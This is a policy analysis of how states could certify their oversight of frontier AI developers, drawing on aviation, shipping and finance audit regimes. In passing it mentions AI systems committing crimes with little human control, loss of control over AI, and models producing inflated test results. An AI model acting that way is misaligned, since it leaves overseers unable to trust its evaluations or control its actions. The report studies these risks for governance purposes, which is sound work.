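The two example numbers are poorly matched. A thousand chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, so a data centre with 500 of them could reach it in just over three weeks without needing a licence. The developer would still need one, but no data-centre operator would have to report the run. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP fits the chip limit better, since 1,000 chips would take more than three years to reach it. Trager and colleagues suggest that total computing speed might be a better measure than the number of chips. They also want regulators to consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are, so that an operator can't avoid needing a licence by splitting one large cluster into several small ones.

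Both numbers date from 2023, and the one for models was low even then, since GPT-4 had already far exceeded it. Between 50 and 100 models were above that threshold in mid-2025, and there are certainly more now. Regulators who used it today would have to license many models that are far from the frontier. Legislators have since chosen higher numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. All of these thresholds will become outdated as algorithms improve, so a standard might do better to describe the kind of model it is meant to cover and put the number in an annex.

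### Prescribing the method or the result

Governments could write most of these requirements either as rules that specify exactly what a state must do or as outcomes it must achieve. The following two versions of a requirement to protect weights from theft are invented to show the difference.

The standard would require a state to make every licensed developer encrypt its model weights, let no more than 50 named employees copy them, record every copy, and pay an outside firm once a year to try to steal the weights.

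> *As an outcome:* The state shall ensure that licensed developers protect their model weights well enough to defeat a well-funded criminal group.

An auditor could check compliance fairly quickly by reading the statute, the regulator's inspection reports and a sample of the developers' records. Two auditors would probably reach the same conclusion, which matters if a country could lose trade by failing the audit. But a developer can comply fully and still lose its model weights. For instance, the rule limits which employees may copy the weights but does not mention AI agents, which now do much of the work inside AI companies. Even careful enforcement would leave this gap until the rule was amended.

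An outcome-based standard would cover AI agents without amendment and let a state choose measures that suit its legal system and the size of its developers. But compliance would be much harder to audit. Thefts of frontier models are presumably rare, and a good thief leaves few traces, so the absence of any known theft does little to show that models are secure. The auditor would have to judge from indirect evidence, such as how often hired testers break in and what the regulator does about it, and a state that failed could dispute that judgement at length. The word "ensure" is also risky for states because, read literally, it creates an obligation of result, which a single theft would breach.

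The IAIO would probably use some of each, since it would look at both a state's laws and their results.

A commentary on the legal analysis website Mondaq argues that the government should require companies to have effective controls and to have qualified outsiders test them, but should leave most of the technical detail to the companies and testers, because regulations that prescribe every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. To protect model weights, each developer would write its own security plan, pay for a test of it and fix any weaknesses. An auditor could check that it had done all three. But a company could write an undemanding plan and follow it perfectly, so the regulator would need the power to reject inadequate plans, and staff with the expertise to recognize them.

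A workable standard would probably mix these approaches. Precise rules suit deadlines and the regulator's legal powers, because a regulator either can or cannot order a company to hand over its test results. The quality of a developer's safety work is harder to specify in a rule, so some reliance on plans and outcomes seems unavoidable there.

### Changing the standard

The IAIO would develop its standards with national regulators and firms. It would also collect information about new risks from all its members, so its staff would be an obvious source of proposals. Trager and colleagues would separate the design of the organisation from the contents of the standard. They want a summit to start the work and governments to agree within six months on the organisation's structure, including how it creates standards.

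Developers would also want to propose changes. They know the most about the technology but have the most to gain from lenient wording. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern. They cite the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier, as a model for resisting it, because the Council gives environmental and social groups as much weight as business. National regulators might be the most useful source of proposals, because they would read the incident reports and see which rules had failed.

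Each state would then have to put the change into its own law, which can be slow. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after those 19 months developers could match a model at the original threshold with less than a fifth of the computation. States could avoid most of this delay by putting the duties in a statute and the numbers in a regulation that the domestic regulator can change itself. Some legislatures would dislike giving a regulator that freedom, especially if the new numbers came from abroad.

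### What governments require now

CSIS compared nine sets of rules, bills and voluntary commitments for frontier developers, up to June 2026. They include the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, and three American state measures: S.B. 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the recently approved S.B. 315 in Illinois. All nine contain the same four duties: a developer must adopt a safety framework that sets out how it manages severe risks, assess the risks of its models, take measures to reduce them, and publish the framework, though it may redact or summarise parts.

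They agree much less about which developers, models and harms the duties cover. American bills typically cover only developers above a high threshold of computation, and often set a minimum for revenue or computing cost too. The EU's threshold is lower, and officials can also designate a smaller model if they think it poses a systemic risk. All the American bills that CSIS examined cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most add loss of control over AI. The bills define a catastrophe as harm on the order of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

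Outside audits are the most disputed requirement. New York's bill originally made them compulsory, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's bill added a similar requirement in July 2025 and then dropped it. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois made outside audits compulsory a year later. The EU's AI Act does not require them, although the code of practice calls for outside evaluation in some cases.

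China regulates AI services offered to the public more than frontier models themselves. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice the company needs clearance before launch, which is the closest thing to a licence in any of the countries compared here. But the assessment is largely about content, including political content, and the measures do not cover models used only inside a company. A Chinese framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and AI's potential to help people make weapons, but it isn't binding.

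### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration had not published the rules it was discussing with the companies.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'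 accord*.

The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to have "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and use. Alignment here means roughly that a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promise to meet to develop common standards, and the accord adds that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or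 regulations".

The Accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, according to the commentary on Mondaq. It does not define an independent auditor or require companies to publish audit results. It also does not specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose its own auditor, agree on an easy test and not publish the result.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set some dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to "having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027", and each "will aim" to have its board committee review its compliance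 by the same date. They promised only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, according to the statement reproduced in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

By these dates, companies could hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will work on the Accord together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls. The companies under audit will therefore have a large say in what the auditors look for.

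For a compliance-based rule, the more serious gap is that the Accord requires almost nothing of the government. Even if all six companies kept every promise, the United States would still have no federal regulator with the power to demand an audit report. An international auditor would have to look to the laws of individual US states instead. The Trump administration wants to override many of those laws, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

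The table compares the requirements of the EU, China, California, New York and Illinois with the voluntary commitments in the Accord.

| | Element | Where it exists | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Assess a model's risks | All six | China concentrates on content, and the others on severe harm |
| All | Reduce the risks found | All six | Mostly left to the developer, except for China's content rules |
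| Some | Publish a safety framework | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Developers may redact it |
| Some | Protect model weights | EU, California, New York, Illinois | The Accord mentions cybersecurity but not theft of weights |
| Some | Report serious incidents | At least the EU, California and New York | 72 hours in New York; in California and the EU the deadline depends on severity |
| Some | Protect whistleblowers | EU, California, Illinois | New York's RAISE Act has no such protection |
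| Some | Hire an outside auditor | Illinois, the Accord | Compulsory only in Illinois |
| Some | Register with or notify the government | EU, China, New York | China's filing works much like permission to launch |
| Some | Let officials order a model or service off the market | EU, China | California and New York rely on fines |
| None | Get a licence before training a model | | The IAIO sketch includes it |
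| None | Make data centres report customers' large training runs | | The IAIO sketch includes it |
| None | Build a kill switch | | California's vetoed S.B. 1047 included it |

Liability is hard to fit into the table because it depends so much on general law. For instance, the EU's revised rules on defective products cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

### Whether there is enough agreement to write a minimum

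Trager and colleagues propose that states adopt their plan only once there is enough international consensus on minimum standards. In 2023, they thought governments and others still had to build that consensus. CSIS now sees an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models, centred on safety frameworks that developers write and publish. It calls this consensus "imperfect" and warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have often held up legislation.

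Adding China and the Accord to the comparison weakens the case further, because only two of the four duties that CSIS found in all the rules it compared are still shared, and even those two mean different things in different places. China and California could both accept a treaty that required developers to "assess and reduce serious risks" and still regulate different things. A minimum standard would therefore need to list the harms it covers. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks look like the easiest to agree on, since the EU, the American bills and the Accord all cover them, and China's non-binding framework suggests some Chinese interest in them too.

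People can also draw opposite conclusions from the agreement that does exist. CSIS found that the strictest American bills failed, while modest ones that require what companies already do became law. An optimist would say that a minimum based on existing practice is easy to sign, and that states could tighten it once a certifying body existed. But if every leading AI country already met the minimum, certification would change nothing in the countries where companies build frontier models. Any trade penalties would fall mainly on countries that have no frontier developers and had not yet passed a law.

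The EU and the three American states could probably agree today on a minimum of safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, with precise deadlines. That would be worth having, particularly the reports, but it is far less than the licensing scheme of 2023. The regulator's power to stop a developer would be much harder to agree on. The EU and China already have a version of this power, but the US government has so far asked its companies to supervise themselves.

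## How aviation, shipping and finance audit states

A state that promised to oversee its AI developers would be asking other governments to trust laws, officials and case files that they rarely see. Auditors in aviation, shipping and finance face the same problem and handle it in much the same way. The audited state first describes its own laws and institutions. A team made up mostly of officials from other countries studies the description, visits, and reports what is missing. The state then promises to fix the problems, and somebody later checks whether it has. The procedures differ most in what the auditors score, how often they visit and how much the public learns.

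### Aviation: hundreds of questions and one score

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors assess whether each national aviation authority is fit to inspect airlines and aircraft, and leave those inspections to the authority.

They divide the authority's work into eight "critical elements". The table gives average percentage scores for 159 states, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

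| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | An aviation law that lets the authority inspect and enforce | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Regulations | Detailed national rules in line with international standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and continuing training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
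| Guidance and tools | Written procedures, equipment and safety information for staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing | Checks before anyone receives a licence or certificate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | Continuing inspection of the people and companies that hold one | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | Prompt correction, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The scores come from "protocol questions", each of which tests one critical element in one area of aviation, such as pilot licensing or aircraft maintenance. For audits from 2022 to 2024, ICAO used a set of 790. The auditors mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A country that builds no aircraft, for instance, can skip the questions about aircraft design. The burden of proof is on the state, because a question counts as not satisfactory if the auditors can't get enough evidence of compliance.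 ICAO then calculates the state's "effective implementation":

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfied 490 of 700 applicable questions would score 70%, slightly above the average of 68.67% at the end of 2024. Ten years earlier, the average was 62.47%.

The formula gives every question the same weight, so a high score can hide a serious gap. Suppose 700 questions apply to a state, of which 550 concern its laws, organisation, staff and guidance, and 150 concern licensing, surveillance and resolving problems. If the state satisfied all of the 550 and none of the 150, it would score 79% without supervising anybody. ICAO therefore also applies the formula separately to the questions on licensing, surveillance and resolving problems, on which this state would score zero, and to a set of priority questions that matter most to flight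 safety.

An expert group quoted in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* advised that the measure depends on a "focused, balanced, and comprehensive" set of questions. ICAO recalculates scores whenever it revises the questions, so a state's score can change without any change in the country itself.

Since 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously. States use an online platform to file information about their aviation industry, laws and progress. ICAO doesn't verify this information, but uses it, along with earlier results and the amount of aviation in each state, to decide which states to visit and what to look at. There is no fixed interval between audits. ICAO counted 36 audits in the three years to December 2024, plus six narrower ones. At that pace, fully auditing all 193 member states would take about 16 years. ICAO has audited 187 of them at least once since 1999; the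 exceptions are Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, which the state has to address in a corrective action plan. ICAO changes the mark only after verifying the evidence. It can do this from its headquarters for most questions about laws, regulations and written procedures, using documents the state sends. It generally has to send a team to confirm that inspectors are doing their job, so a state can get credit for a new law more easily than for enforcing one.

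ICAO can declare a Significant Safety Concern to warn other countries of a particular danger that needs attention now, which the audit score does not show. It does so when a state lets an airline or other operator that does not meet the minimum requirements keep an approval, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. All member states can see these declarations, along with the audit reports and individual findings, and can act on them, for example by restricting that state's airlines.

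### Shipping: a visit every nine years or so

The IMO Member State Audit Scheme became compulsory in January 2016, after a voluntary phase. It covers treaties on safety at sea, pollution from ships, seafarer training, load limits, tonnage measurement and collision avoidance. Auditors examine a state in up to three roles: a flag state that registers ships, a port state that inspects foreign ships, and a coastal state with duties in its own waters.

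IMO (2025) sets out the current rules. The state and IMO's secretary-general first sign a memorandum of cooperation, without which no audit can proceed. At least six months before the visit, the state completes a questionnaire about its maritime authorities. It also lists the national law that implements each treaty obligation and the agency responsible, and reports what it has done about earlier shortcomings. According to IMO (2023), the auditors are IMO staff and government officials nominated by member states. During the visit they read documents, interview officials and examine how the authorities work. They record a "finding" if the state has broken a binding requirement and an "observation" if it has departed from a recommended one.

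The state then has up to three years to correct the shortcomings the auditors found, and the auditors follow up three to four years after the visit. IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026) describes the results as partly disappointing. Some states made notable progress, but overall states fixed a limited number of shortcomings, and not every state reported what it had done.

The IMO says it audited 168 member states, 94% of its membership, in the first compulsory cycle. The second cycle starts in July 2027 and should end in December 2036. The rules allow up to nine years per cycle. Panama, which has one of the world's largest ship registers, is not due for another audit until at least July 2035. That gap would be very long for AI if the computation needed to match a given model really falls by two-thirds each year.

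IMO is adding its own continuous monitoring to cover the years between visits. States are to keep their information up to date online, and each batch of audits will start with the states that have the most unresolved shortcomings. To qualify for a shorter visit, a state needs an average of at least 70% across three measures: the share of its corrective actions it has completed, the share of applicable treaty obligations that its laws appear to meet, and the share of its questionnaire answers that indicate compliance.

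A state could therefore qualify with good paperwork even if it had completed only 30% of its corrective actions. If it scored 95% and 90% on the other two measures, its average would be just under 72%. The auditors still could not skip any section of the standard with an open finding, but they could skip sections where the state's laws and answers looked fine and nobody had found a problem.

Shipping audits are also the most private of the three. The interim report is confidential. The final report goes to all member states, but the public sees it only if the audited state agreed to publication before the audit. Under the new rules, IMO will publish at least a chart of each audited state's scores in nine areas. The scores in its sample chart average 58% but range from 20% to 86%, so a reader would learn little from the average alone. IMO's accounts of the first cycle give no average score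 for real states.

### Finance: one rating for the law and another for results

FATF and nine regional bodies evaluate more than 200 jurisdictions against the same 40 Recommendations. These include making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers, and freezing terrorists' assets. In a "mutual evaluation", experts from several governments assess another country, although the IMF or the World Bank sometimes conducts the assessment instead.

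The country first describes its laws and institutions, and the assessors study them before they travel. They then spend about two weeks in the country, questioning ministries, police, prosecutors and supervisors as well as banks and other private firms. The country comments on the draft report. A plenary of all members discusses the disputed ratings and adopts the report, which FATF then publishes. Anyone can read why a country received each rating, which is rarely possible in shipping.

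Each country receives 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation, and 11 for effectiveness, one for each "Immediate Outcome". An outcome is a goal that the whole system should achieve, such as supervisors making banks manage their risks, or courts punishing money launderers. FATF (2022) defines the two scales as follows.

| Technical compliance | Shortcomings in the law | Effectiveness | How far the country achieves the outcome |
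|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all, or hardly |

FATF treats the top two ratings on each scale as satisfactory. A country could be rated "compliant" for a law that lets its regulator inspect and fine banks, but "low" for supervision because the regulator rarely visits them.

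After publication, the country reports regularly on its progress, and more often if its ratings were poor. It can earn better ratings for technical compliance as it changes its laws. The weakest performers face a closer review, after which FATF may add them to its public lists.

FATF and the regional bodies began a round of evaluations in 2013 and had covered 120 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. FATF promised a significantly shorter cycle for the next round and has since set it at about six years. A country's rating could still be several years out of date, though less so than in shipping.

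### Laws that exist on paper

In 2022, FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012. The figure for effectiveness was 21%. Governments therefore seem to have been much better at passing laws against money laundering than at getting results from them. Both figures are averages across many ratings, so the 76% doesn't mean that three-quarters of countries met all 40 Recommendations.

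The gap between having laws and enforcing them is wide in the areas that most resemble AI oversight. Only 10% of countries were effective at supervising banks and other private firms, and 97% had low or moderate ratings for the measures that private firms take against money laundering. While 52% of countries had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, only 9% enforced them effectively. eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022* describes a similar pattern in the regional body for much of Europe. Its members did very well on some Recommendations about legislation but poorly on supervising the financial sector.

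The comparison between 76% and 21% somewhat exaggerates the problem. FATF used the latest available ratings for technical compliance, including improvements since the evaluation, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the share of countries with a satisfactory rating rose from 51% at the time of evaluation to 75% after follow-up. Some of those countries have presumably become more effective too, which the published effectiveness figure doesn't reflect, but this is unlikely to account for most of the 55-point gap.

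Aviation has the same problem in a milder form. States' capacity to supervise aviation has improved faster than their supervision itself. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores rose by 9.6 points for the five elements that concern laws, organisation, staff and guidance, but by only 3.7 points for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems.

The contrast is sharpest in Western and Central Africa. States there averaged 82.6% for aviation legislation in 2024, close to the 84.5% average for Europe and the North Atlantic. But they averaged 35.7% for resolving safety problems, compared with 70.5% for the European group.

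Lack of money and staff explains much of this. According to ICAO, 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident-investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people, partly because industry pays more. Some 35% have no effective way to ensure that these authorities are adequately funded. ICAO suggests that states without enough expertise delegate some tasks to a regional organisation or another state. Trager and colleagues would similarly let weak states delegate tasks to the IAIO. But ICAO warns that a state that delegates remains responsible and still needs people who can understand the delegate's reports.

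Some paper compliance looks more deliberate, or at least more convenient. ICAO found that many authorities write their guidance for inspectors of air traffic services to mirror the audit's protocol questions, often without making clear what the inspector should check and how. Such guidance would let an authority show an auditor that guidance exists, but it wouldn't much help an inspector. Publishing the questions in advance is fair to states and tells them what other countries expect, but it also lets them prepare for the audit without improving their oversight.

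Laws that look complete can also be out of date. ICAO found that a third of states lack comprehensive procedures for updating their laws and regulations when international standards change. Among states that had copied or adapted another country's regulations, 35% had no full process for keeping them current. This would be a serious weakness in AI rules, because computing thresholds go out of date quickly.

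### Why FATF began to rate effectiveness

Before 2013, FATF's assessors gave each Recommendation a single rating that covered both the law and its use. A middling rating could mean a weak law or a good law that nobody enforced, and a government that wanted a better rating would naturally start by changing its laws. In the round that began in 2013, assessors started to rate effectiveness separately, with a rating for each outcome. A country could no longer make up for a lack of prosecutions with well-written laws, and readers could see whether the problem was the law or its enforcement.

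This change also makes the rise from 36% to 76% harder to interpret. If the 2012 figure comes from the older ratings, as its date suggests, poor enforcement lowered it, and some of the improvement since then would come from judging the law by itself. FATF also revised the Recommendations in 2012, so countries were not assessed against quite the same standards.

Separate ratings did make governments do new things. In a sample of 59 countries, more than 90% had assessed their risks of money laundering and terrorist financing by the time of the visit, and more than half were doing so for the first time. Governments are supposed to use these assessments to decide where to send investigators. Without one, a country can prosecute many people and still miss its biggest launderers.

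But nearly two-thirds of the sample had finished their assessment within a year of the visit, and about a third of those within six months. FATF's explanation is that governments had not had time to turn the assessments into policy. The timing is also what one would expect if governments were preparing for inspection. Both are probably true of many countries, and in either case the assessors arrived too early to see whether the new policies worked.

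FATF acknowledges that many countries still take a "tick box" approach to laws and do not focus on results. Its follow-up process may have encouraged this. A country that passed a missing law could soon ask for a better technical rating, but one that improved enforcement usually got no credit until the next evaluation, perhaps ten years later. The new round of evaluations is meant to correct this with shorter cycles, more attention to each country's main risks, and follow-up focused on specific actions, but it will be some years before anyone can tell whether it has worked.

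So a separate rating exposed weak enforcement but did not fix it. The rating still helps foreign governments decide how far to trust another country's regulator. If an AI audit produced only one combined score, a country with strong laws could pass despite weak enforcement.

### Bias and bargaining

Most of the people who audit states work for other states. They know the work from experience, and a government may take criticism better from officials who face the same difficulties at home. But they also have reasons to be lenient, because their own countries will be audited too and their governments have other dealings with the one under review. Countries outside the group that writes the standards may worry instead that auditors will be harder on them.

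The three bodies publish little direct evidence of bias, partly because any bargaining would take place over confidential drafts. The rules do give states some room to bargain. Under IMO's rules, the audited state sees the auditors' CVs before agreeing to the team, and it must also agree to the timetable and accept the executive summary. If auditors on a shortened visit find something worrying in an area they had planned to skip, the team leader needs the state's agreement to look into it. A state could use these rights reasonably, for example to reject an auditor from a hostile neighbour. But outsiders can't compare the interim report with the final one, so they can't see what the state changed.

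In finance, one rating can affect whether a country risks a public warning. FATF singles out six of its Recommendations as vital for any country. A country rated partially compliant or worse on three of them may face a closer review that can end in such a warning. A country with exactly three such ratings would avoid that trigger if it persuaded the plenary to raise one. A determined delegation would often have grounds to argue, because the difference between "moderate" and "minor" shortcomings is a matter of judgement. This does not show that countries win such arguments for reasons other than merit.

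FATF's own members receive satisfactory ratings more often than countries that belong only to regional bodies. The shares are 85% and 73% for technical compliance, and 43% and 14% for effectiveness, which depends far more on the assessors' judgement. Favouritism towards members could explain these gaps, but so could the better-funded police and regulators that rich countries with large financial centres generally have. The assessors were also not very generous to members, since more than half of the members' effectiveness ratings were unsatisfactory. A better test for favouritism would be to have two independent teams rate the same country without conferring.

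Aviation offers some evidence about the consistency of audits, although not about bias in particular. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits between 2014 and 2024. The state's score rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO emphasises the average overall gain of 4.94 points and credits the audit programme for it. The falls show that auditors are willing to mark a state down, which is reassuring. But the changes are large for something as slow-moving as a national bureaucracy. Some authorities may really have improved or declined that much between audits, but different auditors or revised questions could also have produced some of the change. If AI trade depended on a state scoring above 70%, say, a swing of 15 or 20 points could determine whether it qualified.

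States can also influence an audit by delaying it. ICAO postponed ten activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024, which it called a significant increase. In response, it asked states to give at least 120 days' notice and, if they give less without exceptional reasons, to reimburse costs it cannot recover. It now lists each postponement, with the reason, in a plan that other member states can read. If a state keeps delaying, ICAO can demand information and may eventually declare a Significant Safety Concern. IMO requires six months' notice and leaves the decision to its Council.

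The bodies respond to the charge of bias mainly by standardising their audits. ICAO argues that using the same questions everywhere makes its audits consistent and fair, and outside auditors check the programme against an international quality standard. ICAO also reports that 94% of states that gave feedback were satisfied, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the audits are rigorous. IMO requires its auditors to act independently of both their own government and the one they are auditing. Its revised rules also require governments to nominate people with auditing experience. FATF and the regional bodies use a single method and publish their reasoning, so critics can at least challenge a rating.

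These measures guard against carelessness better than they guard against political favoritism. Standard questions limit what auditors can ask, but auditors can still give a powerful country more benefit of the doubt. Publishing full reports probably helps more, because readers can see when a rating is too lenient for the problems described. An AI body would find this difficult to copy, since a full report on how a regulator supervises frontier developers might reveal the developers' security weaknesses.

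### What the auditors can and cannot observe

ICAO's auditors can see whether an authority has inspectors, whether they are trained, and whether they followed up on the problems they found, but they see less of what the inspectors missed. If an authority's files show 40 inspections of an airline and no serious defects, the airline may be excellent or the inspectors may be poor. The auditors also depend on access. In Afghanistan and Iraq, ICAO has carried out only document-based audits, which don't produce a score by themselves. States also have difficulty supervising their own services. More than 40% lack an effective system for supervising air traffic controllers, and ICAO notes that this supervision is harder where the regulator and the air traffic service are under the same management. A government that both regulated AI and trained its own models would have the same conflict of interest.

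IMO's auditors can trace a treaty obligation through national law to the agency that should enforce it, and ask that agency for its records. They examine only treaties that are in force for the state concerned, so a country that never joined a pollution treaty cannot fail an audit for ignoring it. This limit is legally reasonable, but it means that a clean report can cover a narrow set of obligations. Between audits, IMO relies largely on information from the state. Its staff check that information but don't treat the check as an audit, and a problem nobody reports may go unnoticed until the next audit.

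FATF's assessors have the hardest task, because successful money laundering goes undetected. They can count prosecutions, confiscations and inspections, and ask bankers whether anyone supervises them, but a fall in prosecutions may mean either less money laundering or less effort to find it. The assessors judge effectiveness by comparing what the authorities do with the risks the country faces, and the best account of those risks often comes from the country itself.

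Aviation crashes are public, so ICAO can compare its audit results with them. It has plotted fatal accidents since 1975 against a projection based on traffic growth and the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. Accidents fell well below the projection after the audits began. ICAO partly credits better technology and other safety measures, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the audits. Still, a country with high audit scores and frequent crashes would soon attract questions. Shipping audits can be checked in a similar way, against the defects that foreign ports find on a state's ships.

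AI would probably fall between aviation and finance in how easily failures are detected. A disaster that a model helped to cause would be hard to overlook, although investigators might struggle to establish the model's part in it. A stolen model, an unreported training run or a withheld test result could leave as little trace as laundered money.

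## How a state could show that it oversees AI properly

A government could offer other countries seven kinds of evidence that it supervises its AI developers. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are its own report, its published laws and budgets, its regulator's case files, its records of incidents, independent audits of developers, inventories of data centres and chips, and tests that its experts run jointly with foreign experts.

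The order is only rough, because evidence can be strong by being hard for the state to fake or by bearing directly on whether the regulator does its job. A count of chips is fairly hard to fake, but it can't be used to assess the regulator's judgement. A case file records that judgement, but officials can tidy it up before anyone else reads it.

### Reports, laws and budgets

A state's own report mainly helps auditors decide where to start. It also commits the government to statements that others can check later, which gives officials a reason to be careful. But a report can mislead without being false. For example, "Inspectors visited every licensed developer last year" would be true even if each visit lasted only an hour, or if only three of the country's ten frontier developers had licences.

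Laws are hard to misrepresent because anyone can read them. A statute can prove that the regulator has the power to halt a training run, but not that it would use that power against the country's most valuable company. Auditors can learn a little more from the regulator's budget, since a regulator with no money for inspectors can't carry out inspections. A generous budget is weaker evidence of oversight, because the money may go unspent or pay for promoting AI. Auditors would learn more by comparing the number of technical posts in the budget with the number filled.

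### Case files and incident records

Auditors with access to the regulator's files could follow a single case from start to finish. The file on a licence application should contain what the developer sent, the regulator's questions, the answers and the decision. If the regulator never asked about anything the developer hadn't volunteered, it was probably just processing paperwork. If the regulator found a problem, the file should record the case until the developer fixed it or paid a penalty.

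The auditors should choose the files themselves and include plenty of approvals, because a weak regulator does most of its damage by approving things. Even so, a state that expects an audit will train its staff to write good files, and a well-written file can make a bad decision look reasonable.

The number of recorded incidents is hard to interpret by itself. Five reports in a year could mean that a country's AI systems are safe or that most incidents go unreported, and the number will usually rise when a regulator starts doing its job well. Auditors would learn more from incidents that came to light outside the reporting system. In the Medicare portal case, for example, they could ask when the American authorities first heard about the incident and from whom.

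Comparing two lists of incidents can also give a rough idea of how many the regulator misses. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the regulator logged 30 serious incidents in a year, while foreign governments, journalists and researchers separately learned of 20, 6 of which were also in its log. The regulator logged 30% of the incidents that outsiders knew about. If it logged the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 (30 ÷ 0.3) and it missed about 70. The true total would probably be higher, because an incident serious enough to reach a newspaper is also more likely to reach the regulator.

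### Audits of developers, chip inventories and joint tests

An independent audit can show whether a developer protects its models and follows its own safety plan. But a careful company can do well in an audit even if its regulator is lax, so the audit alone does not show that the state oversees AI properly. The state would also need records showing that the regulator read the audit and acted on it.

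Some outside assessments also check less than the word "independent" suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes one kind in which outsiders mainly provide a developer with expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, and do less to check its safety claims. A government could truthfully list such work among its independent audits. Fathom, an American nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be separate entities. Separation helps, but a tester that relies on the developer for fees and model access still has a reason not to offend it.

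An inventory of chips is useful because auditors can compare it with records that the state doesn't control. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are, and they recommend exploring a registry with a unique number for each chip. If manufacturers' records showed that 50,000 chips went to a country and its data centres declared 46,000, the missing 4,000 might be broken, in storage, resold abroad or hidden. An unexplained gap of 8% would matter, because 4,000 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in about 29 days. If the records matched, auditors would know where the chips were but not what they were computing.

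In a joint test, evaluators from two countries test the same system and compare results. Korea and Singapore recently ran one to see whether AI agents leaked data, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Joint tests are hard to fake because the foreign experts see the system's behaviour for themselves, but the state may choose which system they see. The article also warns that models can produce inflated test results and that test environments can differ from the real world.

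A joint test also shows more about a country's testers than about its regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff may be excellent, but the United States has no federal law on frontier AI that would let a regulator make those companies act on the results.

### The 24-country assessment

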